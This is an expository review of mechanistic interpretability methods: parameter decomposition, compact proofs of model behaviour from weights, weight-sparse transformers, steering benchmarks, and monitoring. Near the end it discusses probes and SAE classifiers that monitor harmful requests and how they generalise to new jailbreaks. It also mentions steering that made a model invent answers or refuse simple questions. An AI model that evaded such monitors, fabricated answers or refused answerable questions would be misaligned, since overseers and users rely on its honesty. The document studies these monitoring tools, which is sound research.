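### How VPD chooses the parts

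In April 2026 Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, published adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) and applied it to a whole language model, apart from the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. A second network receives the model's activations and predicts the importance g of every part at every token, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each part by a mask

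m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is any number from 0 to 1. A part with g = 1 always stays fully on, while a part with g = 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1. The remainder Δ always has g = 0, so the model should work without it.

The parts and the second network train together to minimise

loss = ½ × random-mask error + ½ × worst-mask error + a × importance + b × frequency + c × remainder

- The *random-mask error* compares the masked model's output with the original's when the r's are random. It uses the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge.
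- The *worst-mask error* is the same comparison after an automatic search has adjusted the r's to make the outputs differ as much as possible.
- *Importance* is the sum of gᵖ over all parts, averaged over tokens. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. This term pushes as many g's as possible to zero.
- *Frequency* adds s × log₂(1 + s) for each part, where s is its total gᵖ over a batch of text, and again averages over tokens. It discourages parts that do two jobs. A part that matters on eight tokens, four for each job, contributes 8 × log₂9 = 25.4 to the sum, while two separate parts contribute 2 × 4 × log₂5 = 18.6.
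- *Remainder* is the average squared size of the numbers in Δ.

The two error terms favour keeping every part on, while the importance term favours switching every part off. The constants a, b and c set the balance between these terms, and Braun and colleagues had to tune a and b for their model.

Based on the dimensions the paper reports, the second network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the decomposed model.

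### Why the unimportant parts must be removable in any combination

It would not be enough to use a weaker rule that only checks whether the output stays the same when all the unimportant parts are switched off together. Braun and colleagues show this with a lookup table. Suppose someone invents a separate part for every text in the data and chooses its numbers so that this part alone gives the right output for that text. They mark each part as important only for its own text, then add one last part to make the total equal the original weights. This decomposition reproduces the model perfectly on the data and needs only one part at a time, but it can be built without looking at how the model works, and it would fail on any new text.

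For example, suppose a network has a single weight of 3, so it triples its input. We could split the weight into 3 + 3 − 3 and mark the first part as important for the input 1, the second for the input 2, and the third for neither. If we keep only the important part for each input, both outputs are correct. But if we leave the second part on when the input is 1, the weight becomes 6 and the output is 6 instead of 3. VPD's rule excludes this split because it also tests the network with some unimportant parts left on.

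The rule also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the model's output on one text and another set does so on a second, then both sets together should still work on both texts. Without this property, explanations of single prompts might never combine into an explanation of the whole model.

Taken literally, though, the rule is too strict for a network with superposition, where inactive circuits interfere slightly with active ones. Suppose 10,000 unused parts each add 0.01 or −0.01 to some number at random. Their total is typically around 1 in either direction. A search that removes only the negative ones leaves a total of about 50, which could change the output even though no single part matters. To make such a search harder, Braun and colleagues evaluate the decomposition with masks that must be the same for a whole batch of texts, so the search has to find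 flaws that affect many texts. They say they don't know how much robustness is enough, and suggest judging by which changes people want to make to the model.

### Results on a small language model

The model has four layers and 67 million weights, and VPD decomposed the 24 matrices that contain 28 million of them. Braun and colleagues allotted 38,912 parts to the decomposition. About 10,000 were in use at the end of training, with an average of 205 active at each token position.

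They then measured the model's prediction loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the correct next token), with different parts switched on. The last column shows how much of the original training compute would produce a model with the same loss.

| What stays on | Prediction loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
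| All parts, with random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Each part multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A loss of 2.71 corresponds to a typical probability of 6.7% for the correct token, and a loss of 2.94 corresponds to 5.3%. So about 2% of the parts in use account for most of the model's performance at a given token, but the performance lost by using only those parts took most of the training to acquire.

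The worst-case results are much weaker. The search for harmful masks can alter only what the second network marked as unimportant, yet the divergence from the original output reaches 0.83 after 20 steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so by the end the masked model is giving high probability to the wrong tokens. Some of this damage may come from the harmless interference described above, but Braun and colleagues think a better decomposition could be substantially more robust.

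VPD works on attention layers as well as MLPs, and most of the attention parts it found are spread across several heads. In the second layer, for example, one part helps tokens attend to the tokens just before them. Removing this part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly. A circuit made of whole heads would divide this mechanism among several components.

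### Comparison with transcoders

Braun and colleagues also trained transcoders on the model, replaced all four MLPs at once, and measured how much the prediction loss rose. VPD raised the loss less for a given number of active parts or latents, under each of three ways of counting them. But they had trained VPD to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer's output, which favoured VPD in this test.

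Training the transcoders on the final output too eliminated VPD's clear lead. One set of transcoders raised the loss by only 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But transcoders trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5 when their inputs contained errors from earlier transcoders, and those trained on inputs with such errors did badly on the original activations. VPD raised the loss by between 0.32 and 0.42 in all the conditions. The transcoders seem to have learned to compensate for one another's errors, which helps the final output but misrepresents what each MLP does.

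VPD's parts were about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder latents in a test where a language model is given several passages that activate a part and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. The parts did well only when Braun and colleagues ignored activations with an importance below 0.1, which they consider fair because those activations contribute almost nothing to the decomposed model's performance.

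VPD was also tested for feature splitting. As its capacity increased eightfold, the number of parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of active transcoder latents grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

Although the number of parts is stable, the parts themselves vary between training runs. Across runs with different random seeds, the directions that VPD's parts write to had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 with their closest counterparts. Ordinary per-layer transcoders scored 0.81, and untrained VPD parts scored 0.13. Transcoders trained on the final output scored slightly lower than VPD, so the training objective may be responsible for the low similarity. Braun and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, it is misleading to call any one set "the network's parts", even when every part comes from the weights.

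### "The princess lost her crown"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. To find out why, Braun and colleagues kept the decomposition fixed and looked for the smallest set of parts that preserved this one prediction.

With everything else switched off, six parts were enough to produce "her" after "The princess lost". Four of them carry information from "princess" to the next position, where it favours a female pronoun. The other two respond to the verb "lost" and favour a pronoun of the right grammatical type. The six parts also produce "her" after "The lady lost", and raise its probability to 90%, well above the original model's.

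That improvement is suspicious, because an accurate copy of a mechanism shouldn't perform better than the original. When a short search chose which of the other parts to leave on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.05%. The six parts promote "her" but don't suppress the routes that lead to other words.

A set of parts required to withstand such a search contained 150 parts, and the search still reduced the probability to 44%. Braun and colleagues traced the two strongest pathways, which were nearly the same as before, and didn't try to explain the rest. They suspect most published methods for finding circuits have the same weakness, since those methods don't search for harmful combinations. But the true number of parts may be lower than 150, because the search can also exploit interference that the model never encounters in ordinary use.

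### Editing the model by hand

If a part does what researchers think it does, changing it should have a predictable effect. Braun and colleagues chose a part in the third layer's MLP that becomes important at the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They kept its reading direction but replaced its writing direction with the one that promotes the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

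Braun and colleagues compared this edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to the weights. With 947 training examples, LoRA changed the emoticons with fewer side effects than the edit did. With ten examples, LoRA still had fewer side effects near the emoticons but had more in the rest of the text. The edit needed no further training, but they say they picked an easy case and tried only one editing technique.

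A follow-up from Goodfire, *Exploration: Fine-Tuning with Parameter Decomposition*, tried to remove the same model's ability to predict German. Multiplying one part by a suitable number made the model's German predictions as bad as random guessing, with little damage to English. Finding this number took about four German tokens, while LoRA needed 32. As Goodfire acknowledges, this comparison understates the data behind the edit, because VPD had already used plenty of German text to find and label the part.

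The edit's side effects are more informative. LoRA damaged French and Spanish, while the edit left both almost untouched, although nobody had asked for that. But the edit also damaged Italian. Examining more of the texts that activate the part suggested that its label, which mentioned only German, was incomplete.

### Larger models

*Linkpost: Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes VPD as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but the VPD team have demonstrated it only on small models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried it on single matrices from larger models. On the odd-one-out test, where guessing scores 20%, VPD's parts scored 37% for GPT-2 small, but only 20% for Gemma-2-2B and 22% for Qwen-3-8B. Ignoring weak importances didn't help much. These scores may understate how well VPD can do, since several of its settings need careful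 tuning for each new model.

Cao and colleagues had more success with their own method. They trained an SAE alongside the parts and paired each part with one latent, so that the part was active exactly when the latent was. The parts had to reproduce the matrix's output on real activations. These parts scored 62% for Gemma and 57% for Qwen. In GPT-2 small, the method also found parts inside the heads of the indirect-object circuit. Removing two of them from one S-Inhibition Head largely suppressed the head's usual attention pattern.

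However, this method drops two of VPD's requirements: that the parts add up to the original matrix, and that the decomposition hold when parts are removed in arbitrary combinations. Cao and colleagues tested both requirements and found that they had mixed or harmful effects on interpretability and editing. But without these requirements, a part may contain something that isn't in the original weights. Cao and colleagues' definition of parameter decomposition even includes transcoders.

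### The split is still chosen by fit

VPD's parts and remainder add up exactly to the model's weights, and any combination of parts is a possible set of weights for the same architecture. Unlike a transcoder, a VPD part can't perform a kind of computation that the original layer couldn't. Researchers can also remove a part without deciding what activation to put in its place, a choice that greatly affects the faithfulness scores of ordinary circuits.

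But the exact sum doesn't identify the right parts, because the lookup table's parts also sum exactly to the weights. Researchers can rule out the lookup table because its parts fail when combined, but they can test for this failure only on a sample of texts and masks. The claim that 205 parts are enough at a typical token is therefore justified by how well the parts fit that sample, even though they are decomposed from the weights. A different sample of text could also lead to a different split, as with the matrix that copies two numbers.

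Some reliance on data is probably unavoidable. Cao and colleagues point out that weights alone don't show which of the possible mechanisms a model uses, and a description of every possible interaction would be useless. But the decomposition is then limited by the data, because a part that was unimportant throughout the sample may matter in a situation the sample didn't include.

The preference for simple parts is another choice. Braun and colleagues say they have no principled measure of how simple a part's computation is, so they use rank and frequency as substitutes. Rank can be misleading. In one theoretical network, 64 separate circuits fall into eight groups, and the eight circuits in each group add up to a single rank-one matrix. A method based only on rank and the number of active parts would gain nothing by separating them. The frequency term is meant to solve this problem, but there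 may be other problems that nobody has noticed.

VPD also assumes that different mechanisms are active at different times. A commenter on the team's post worried that the most important circuits, such as those behind deliberate deception, might be active on a large share of tokens. One of the researchers replied that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if all of them were active on every token.

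Even with a good split, someone has to work out what each part does. Braun and colleagues gave a language model up to 30 example passages for each part, plus token statistics, and asked for a label of about eight words. They noticed that some labels missed important patterns, such as a part responding mainly to the start of a text. The weights show exactly which direction a part reads from, but not that this direction means "German". A label based on examples can also be wrong, as the damage to Italian shows.

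Finally, the parts divide only the matrices, while much of a network's computation happens in the nonlinear steps between them. Two parts that write to the same neuron can have a joint effect that neither has alone. Braun and colleagues draw graphs that reduce each such interaction to one number, which holds only for a single prompt, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph. They are beginning to study these interactions directly. A derivation from the weights would have to describe these interactions and bound the effect of every part it left out, on untested inputs as well as those in the sample.

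## Can an explanation be proved from the weights?

Parameter decomposition still relies on a sample of text to choose its parts. A proof would start from the weights and establish how the network behaves on every input of a given kind, including inputs nobody has run. Researchers have managed this for very small networks, and their attempts show fairly clearly why it is hard for large ones.

### Algorithms read from the weights

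The easiest transformers to read have attention heads but no MLPs. In a one-layer network of this kind, the only nonlinear step turns attention scores into proportions. The rest is multiplication, so researchers can multiply the weight matrices together in advance. The resulting tables give the attention score between any two tokens, what a head adds to the output when it attends to a given token, and the last token's direct effect on the output. Apart from some smaller terms for position, these tables describe the whole network.

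The best-known example with an MLP is modular addition, such as 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a one-layer transformer had learned to do this with trigonometry. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the algorithm:

1. Turn a into cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), and do the same for b.
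2. Combine them with the identity cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb), and the matching one for the sine.
3. Score each possible answer c by cos(ω(a + b − c)).

On the 12-hour dial, ω is 30 degrees, so 9 and 5 become 270 and 150 degrees. They add up to 420 degrees, which is the same angle as 60. The answer 2 scores 1, and its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87. With a modulus of 59, the best wrong answer scores 0.994, almost as high as the right one. The network adds up the scores for several values of ω, because a wrong answer that scores this high at one value scores lower at the others.

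Nanda and colleagues supported this account with evidence from the weights, activations and ablations. But they described what entered and left the MLP without explaining how its neurons did the multiplication, so even this leading example was justified partly by how well the account fit what they measured.

### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed using an explanation of a network to prove that its accuracy is at least some number b. Running the network on every input always gives such a proof. It establishes the exact accuracy, but the proof is very long and requires no understanding of the network. Proving that the accuracy is at least zero takes no work. A good explanation should allow a short proof with a high b.

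A wrong explanation can't make the proof invalid. Gross and colleagues assume that anything the explanation leaves out takes the values that would harm accuracy most, so a poor explanation gives a low b. Mean and resample ablation are less strict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see compact proofs as a way to grade how accurate and how simple any causal explanation is.

### Finding the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network had one attention head and no MLP. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to check every one. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy.

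The networks work by attending more to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. The 50 gets almost all the attention in the input 50, 40, 40, 40, but only 53% in 50, 49, 49, 49.

This structure makes most of the checks unnecessary. Pick any wrong answer. Each of the four numbers in the input has a positive weight w, its share of attention before the shares are scaled to add up to one. It also has a push c, which is how far attending to it favours the wrong answer over the right one, with the last number's direct effect included. The network prefers the right answer if

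w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + w₄c₄ < 0

Suppose the input is 50, 20, 30, 10, and ignore position for the moment. If the network gives the right answer for 50, 20, 20, 10 and for 50, 30, 30, 10, then both of those sums are negative. The sum for 50, 20, 30, 10 is exactly their average, so it is negative too, and we don't need to run this input. We only need to check inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). Ignoring order, there are about 179,000 of these, or 1% of the total.

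The resulting bound is looser, and the guaranteed accuracy falls to 95.3%. The proof counts an input as wrong if the model fails on any of the simpler inputs that stand in for it. It also has to allow for the worst order, because position does have a small effect.

To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues avoided looping over three numbers at once. Attention hardly depends on the last number, so they could group together all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for them. They also split the calculation into terms that each involve only two numbers. But minimising the terms separately may use different values for the same number. Suppose one term is 10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2, and another is the reverse. Their total is always 10, but minimising each separately gives a total of 0. Gross and colleagues recovered much of this loss by moving the average of one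 term into the other before minimising.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| At most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Two numbers at a time | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Two at a time, without moving the average | 34.9% | 2 million |

They tried 102 proof strategies, and shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. The bounds also depended on how well the explanation fitted each network. In these networks, attention scores almost entirely follow one simple pattern, rising with the number attended to, whatever the last number is. Among proofs of the same length that relied on this pattern, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that followed it more closely.

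The advantage of proofs over brute force grows quickly with longer inputs. With 20 numbers there are about 10³⁶ possible inputs, and running them all would take 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The proof based on three different numbers took less than two minutes and still guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle was noise, the error left over when a matrix is replaced with a simpler pattern. The table of attention scores is a product of several weight matrices, and replacing the finished table with its simple pattern causes only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix before multiplying, and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. Multiplying the matrices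 out in full avoids this but makes the proof longer.

Depth makes the problem worse. Suppose each layer can at most double the error it receives and adds 0.01 of its own. After ten layers the bound is 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1) = 10.23, even if the actual errors mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why they cancel.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) met the same obstacle in a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. A crosscoder is similar to an SAE but reconstructs several layers from one set of latents. The paper gives a general recipe for turning any crosscoder into a proof, so nobody has to write one by hand for each model. The resulting bound was informative only within a single MLP layer, because the errors for the whole model were too large.

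Much of the error arises when several features feed the same neuron, because applying a ReLU to a sum doesn't generally give the same result as applying it to each term and then adding. On average, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of the total feature input to a neuron. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised this share to 80% but increased reconstruction error by about 20%. Researchers can therefore look for explanations that are easier to prove things about, although this one is still far from yielding a proof for the whole model.

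### Proofs about MLPs

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out what the MLP does in a variant of the modular addition network. This variant pays equal attention to both numbers, so it averages their two points on the circle. The average lies at half the total angle, s = ω(a + b)/2, and the MLP has to double it. Yip and colleagues noticed that the neurons' weights match the formula

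∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) × cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(ω(a + b − c))

where φ runs once around the circle. The right-hand side is the score the algorithm needs. Each neuron handles one value of φ, like one of the thin rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve.

The curve's slope is never more than 2, which limits how far each rectangle can be from the curve. Yip and colleagues could therefore bound the error for all inputs by going through the neurons once. For the four values of ω the network uses, they proved upper bounds of 48–70% on the relative error. The actual error, which they found by trying every input, is 3–5%. The rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and these errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues didn't know how to calculate the cancellation with little computation.

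A failed proof can also be useful. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) examined networks that learn more general operations of the same kind. Earlier researchers believed they had explained these networks, but the paper found structure they had missed and used it to prove bounds for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks for which the proof failed did not fit the new explanation.

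### Guarantees for larger models

With larger models, researchers can prove guarantees only about fewer inputs. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) verified a circuit of three connections in a model the size of GPT-2 small. The circuit chooses a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation. On all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, it agrees with a simple program, and small changes to the final activations don't alter its choice. But Somani first had to remove the model's normalisation steps and replace attention heads in the circuit with short programs, so the proof is about this rebuilt model. For the very similar task of choosing a closing bracket, only a circuit with all 144 heads was exact.

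Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, kept the language model unchanged and bounded how far SAEs and transcoders can depart from it when words are replaced with synonyms. In GPT-2 the gap grew in later layers, and so did the worst cases they could find, so loose bounds weren't the only cause. Retraining one SAE to tighten the bound reduced it by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 strongest latents could be proved to stay among the strongest. They attribute this to GPT-2 itself, which changes its prediction after 21% of single-synonym replacements.

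These bounds apply to one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff built the range of activations for each layer from examples because they couldn't yet follow every possible wording through the whole model.

### Networks with mostly zero weights

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and, at every step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The circuits for 20 simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction loss.

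One circuit with only nine connections closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In this circuit, one neuron fires on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a nested list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

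The connections in these circuits are the model's own weights, but Gao and colleagues tested the circuits mainly by ablation. They say full confidence would require something like causal scrubbing.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether the weights that remain in a sparse model can be understood individually. They removed a weight, noted where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the token is *import* or *from*". For the rule to pass, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only elsewhere had to undo at most 25%. The rule also had to work on ten new samples of text.

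By this test, 15% of the non-zero weights in Gao and colleagues' model were interpretable, compared with 9.6% in another sparse model and 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. The abstract gives 12–31% for sparse models, which doesn't match these stricter results. The rules can refer only to nearby tokens, so the test probably misses some weights that have a clear role. The test also shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

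Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best models. The researchers have begun training sparse models to imitate ordinary ones layer by layer. But a sparse model trained this way is a substitute for the ordinary model, so it has the same drawback as a transcoder.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, made the activations sparse instead, allowing only eight neurons per layer to fire at a time. The MLP's output is then a sum of eight known directions, so they could check whether other methods recover those directions. With both methods given the right dictionary size and number of active latents, transcoders came closer than SAEs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.71 against 0.47.

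### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Researchers have to find a circuit before they can prove anything about it. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads can form 2¹⁴⁴ sets, or about 2 × 10⁴³, which is too many to try. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that, under standard assumptions, many versions of the search problem have no efficient method that works for every network. This is often true even if an approximate answer is acceptable.

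These results are about the worst case, and the networks that training produces may be easier. People routinely solve scheduling problems that are equally hard in theory. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found circuits in vision models that provably agree with the full model over a continuous range of inputs. But the complexity results make it unlikely that a general procedure could take any network and return a circuit guaranteed to be the smallest, so researchers will have to exploit properties specific to trained networks.

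### A theory of training

A theory of how networks learn might identify what is special about them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* calls this theory "learning mechanics" and expresses the hope that it will be to interpretability what physics is to biology. It would predict properties of the trained weights from the architecture, the data and the training rule. The paper argues that the beginnings of this theory already exist, in simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly and in simple laws relating a model's size to its performance.

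Such a theory could help with the noise. If 100 errors of 0.01 all have the same sign, they add up to 1, but if their signs are independent, the total is typically about 0.1. A theory that explained why training leaves errors nearly independent would justify using the smaller total. Gross and colleagues also suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates for the typical case.

However, the result would no longer be a proof about a particular network. In the proposed theory, accurate predictions of the average case matter more than rigorous bounds, and most of the intended predictions are of overall statistics. The theory might show that errors usually cancel, but a given network could be an exception. It also wouldn't, by itself, identify the algorithm a given model uses to find the indirect object.

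### Would AI-written proofs help?

AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs about ordinary software quickly and cheaply. This should help with compact proofs, because until recently someone had to write each one by hand for a particular model and task. An AI system could also try thousands of strategies and find improvements like moving the average, which doubled the guarantee in one family of proofs.

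But programmers usually have a reason for each part of a program, and a proof can follow those reasons. Nobody chose the small leftover numbers in a network's weights. If there is no short reason why their effects cancel, there is no short proof that they do. AI may find patterns in what looks like noise to people, which would make shorter proofs possible. A proof that relied on patterns nobody could follow would still guarantee the network's behaviour, but would do little to explain it.

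### What a proof leaves open

A proof establishes only what its statement covers. The 95.3% guarantee is an average over all inputs, weighted equally, so it allows errors on about 787,000 of them. If someone used the network mainly on lists of nearly equal numbers, such as 50, 49, 49, 49, its accuracy could be far lower without contradicting the theorem. The theorem also doesn't apply to a list of five numbers. Somani found that the verified property fails on an input outside the list of 1,280 prompts.

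Proving high accuracy also doesn't show that the explanation behind the proof is the only one, since two different explanations might both lead to short proofs.

Finally, a proof requires someone to define the right answer for every input. This is easy for the task of finding the largest of four numbers, because the 64 tokens have an agreed order. It is much harder for a claim like "this latent fires on surnames", because nobody has a precise definition of a surname that covers every possible text, including sentences in which "Baker" could be a name or a job.

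## Which uses need more than a good fit?

Nobody can yet prove much about a large language model from its weights, but many uses of interpretability don't require a proof. An explanation that is often wrong can still help someone looking for ideas, but ruling out a dangerous behaviour requires accounting for every part of the network that might produce it. For uses in between, how much evidence is needed depends mostly on how far they go beyond the inputs researchers have tested.

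### Suggesting hypotheses

An explanation that only suggests what to test next can be wrong fairly often, as long as the tests take little effort. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported looking for SAE latents that fired on a set of harmful requests but not on a set of harmless ones, or the reverse. One of the latents that best separated the sets responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier trained on this data could have learned to recognise punctuation instead of harm. Anyone could confirm this by reading the prompts, whether or not the network itself used the latent. Simpler methods can find such flaws too, as Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues showed in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025).

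Latents can also suggest hypotheses about the model. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, describes how researchers studying why models make things up came across latents that seemed to track whether the model knew any facts about a person or thing. The evidence came from steering the model with these latents, which made it invent answers where it would have admitted ignorance, or refuse simple questions that it could have answered.

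### Steering outputs

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations to push the output towards a concept. It works if the direction has the intended effect and does little damage to the rest of the output. Even a dormant direction, which the network doesn't normally use, can meet both conditions.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with other steering methods at two layers each of two Gemma models. For each layer they took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE latents and gave the model ordinary instructions. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The overall score is

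score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives a score of zero.

They also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than a text without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Method | Steering | Detection |
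|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (training a small addition to the weights) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction learned from labelled texts) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled texts | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. It takes almost no computation and did better than the SAEs on both tests. ReFT-r1's score shows that a single direction can steer fairly well, so the SAEs' weakness was in their particular directions.

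Choosing latents using labelled texts greatly improved detection but didn't improve steering. A latent can fire reliably on a concept without making the model write about it. Wu and colleagues also thought the latents' published labels were part of the problem, because these labels often describe single words instead of broader ideas.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*, blamed the low SAE scores in AxBench on the choice of latents. They found that most latents either respond to a recognisable set of words or promote one, but rarely do both. When they kept only the latents that strongly promoted the expected words, the average score at one layer of the larger Gemma model was 0.470, compared with 0.140 in AxBench. But when they repeated AxBench's test without selection, they got 0.387, so three quarters of the improvement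 came from something else, perhaps a different sample of instructions or inconsistent ratings. Selection accounted for most of the gain at the other layer, where AxBench had reported 0.191, the repeat gave 0.293, and selection raised this to 0.546. The averages with selection leave out every concept whose latent was not selected, while the scores for the other methods cover all the concepts.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also found that selecting latents helps. Choosing them by their effect on the model's confidence in its next token doubled the average score for the larger Gemma model, from 0.142 to 0.289.

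The boldest reply came in May 2026, when Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) claimed in the subtitle of *Steering LLMs?* that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Their results are more modest, with SAEs still doing worse than prompting. They describe their better scores as on par with AxBench's score for LoRA, about 0.6 for the model they used, but they plot their scores instead of listing them.

Jørgensen and Hansen's method differed from AxBench in several ways. They labelled latents with the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They dropped rare tags and latents with little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches between latents and tags. They also chose a steering strength for each match, based on 20 answers at every strength. They say AxBench used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength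 separately for every concept.

The comparison with LoRA is also uneven because LoRA's score came from the original concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new labels than it had in AxBench, so the new concepts were probably easier, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too. The procedure also did not work well for steering a second model, Llama-3.1-8B.

These results suggest that SAEs contain some good steering directions, and that finding them requires measuring their effects on the output. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of controlled damage. When they amplified a latent for alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered "Bonsoir" and then warned about the dangers of drinking. That answer scored 1.5 out of 2. They think steering is more useful for checking labels than for controlling models in practice. If amplifying the alcohol latent makes the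 model talk about alcohol, we know what the latent promotes, but we still have to check what normally activates it.

### Monitoring for a known property

A developer who wants to detect harmful requests knows what to look for and can collect labelled examples. They don't have to explain how the network recognises harm. An association between the network's activations and harmful requests, though the weakest kind of evidence, is enough as long as it also holds for requests unlike the examples.

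Smith and colleagues compared SAEs with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations at one layer, with weights fitted to labelled examples. They expected a classifier that uses only a few interpretable SAE latents to cope better with new data, because it should have less opportunity than the probe to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

They trained both kinds of classifier on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks added, and tested them on other datasets with new jailbreaks. They also included harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to capitalize a dangerous question without answering it. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. No single latent could fit the training data. About 20 together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about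 half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAE had discarded relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar kinds of data but by 0.048 on the new kinds, where the monitor would be most needed. A test on familiar data would have shown almost none of this loss.

Smith and colleagues found it hard to say why the SAEs did worse. The SAEs may have learned poor features, or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The linear probe also benefited from what the researchers had learned from the SAE about question marks, since they had cleaned the data before training the probe. But Kantamneni and colleagues tried many other datasets and rarely found an advantage for SAEs. Smith and colleagues concluded that the field had probably invested too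 much in SAEs, and they made research on them a lower priority.

Rare properties are also hard to monitor, because even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 prompts in a million are harmful, and a monitor catches 99 of them while wrongly flagging one harmless prompt in a thousand. It classifies 99.9% of the prompts correctly, but it raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only 9% of its warnings are right. Those warnings may be good enough if a more thorough check follows, but they would be a poor basis for banning users.

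### Editing a model

An edit to the weights applies to every input from then on, so we need to know what else the edited part does. For example, the VPD edit meant to remove only German also damaged Italian. An edit, like steering, can succeed without showing where the model stores something.

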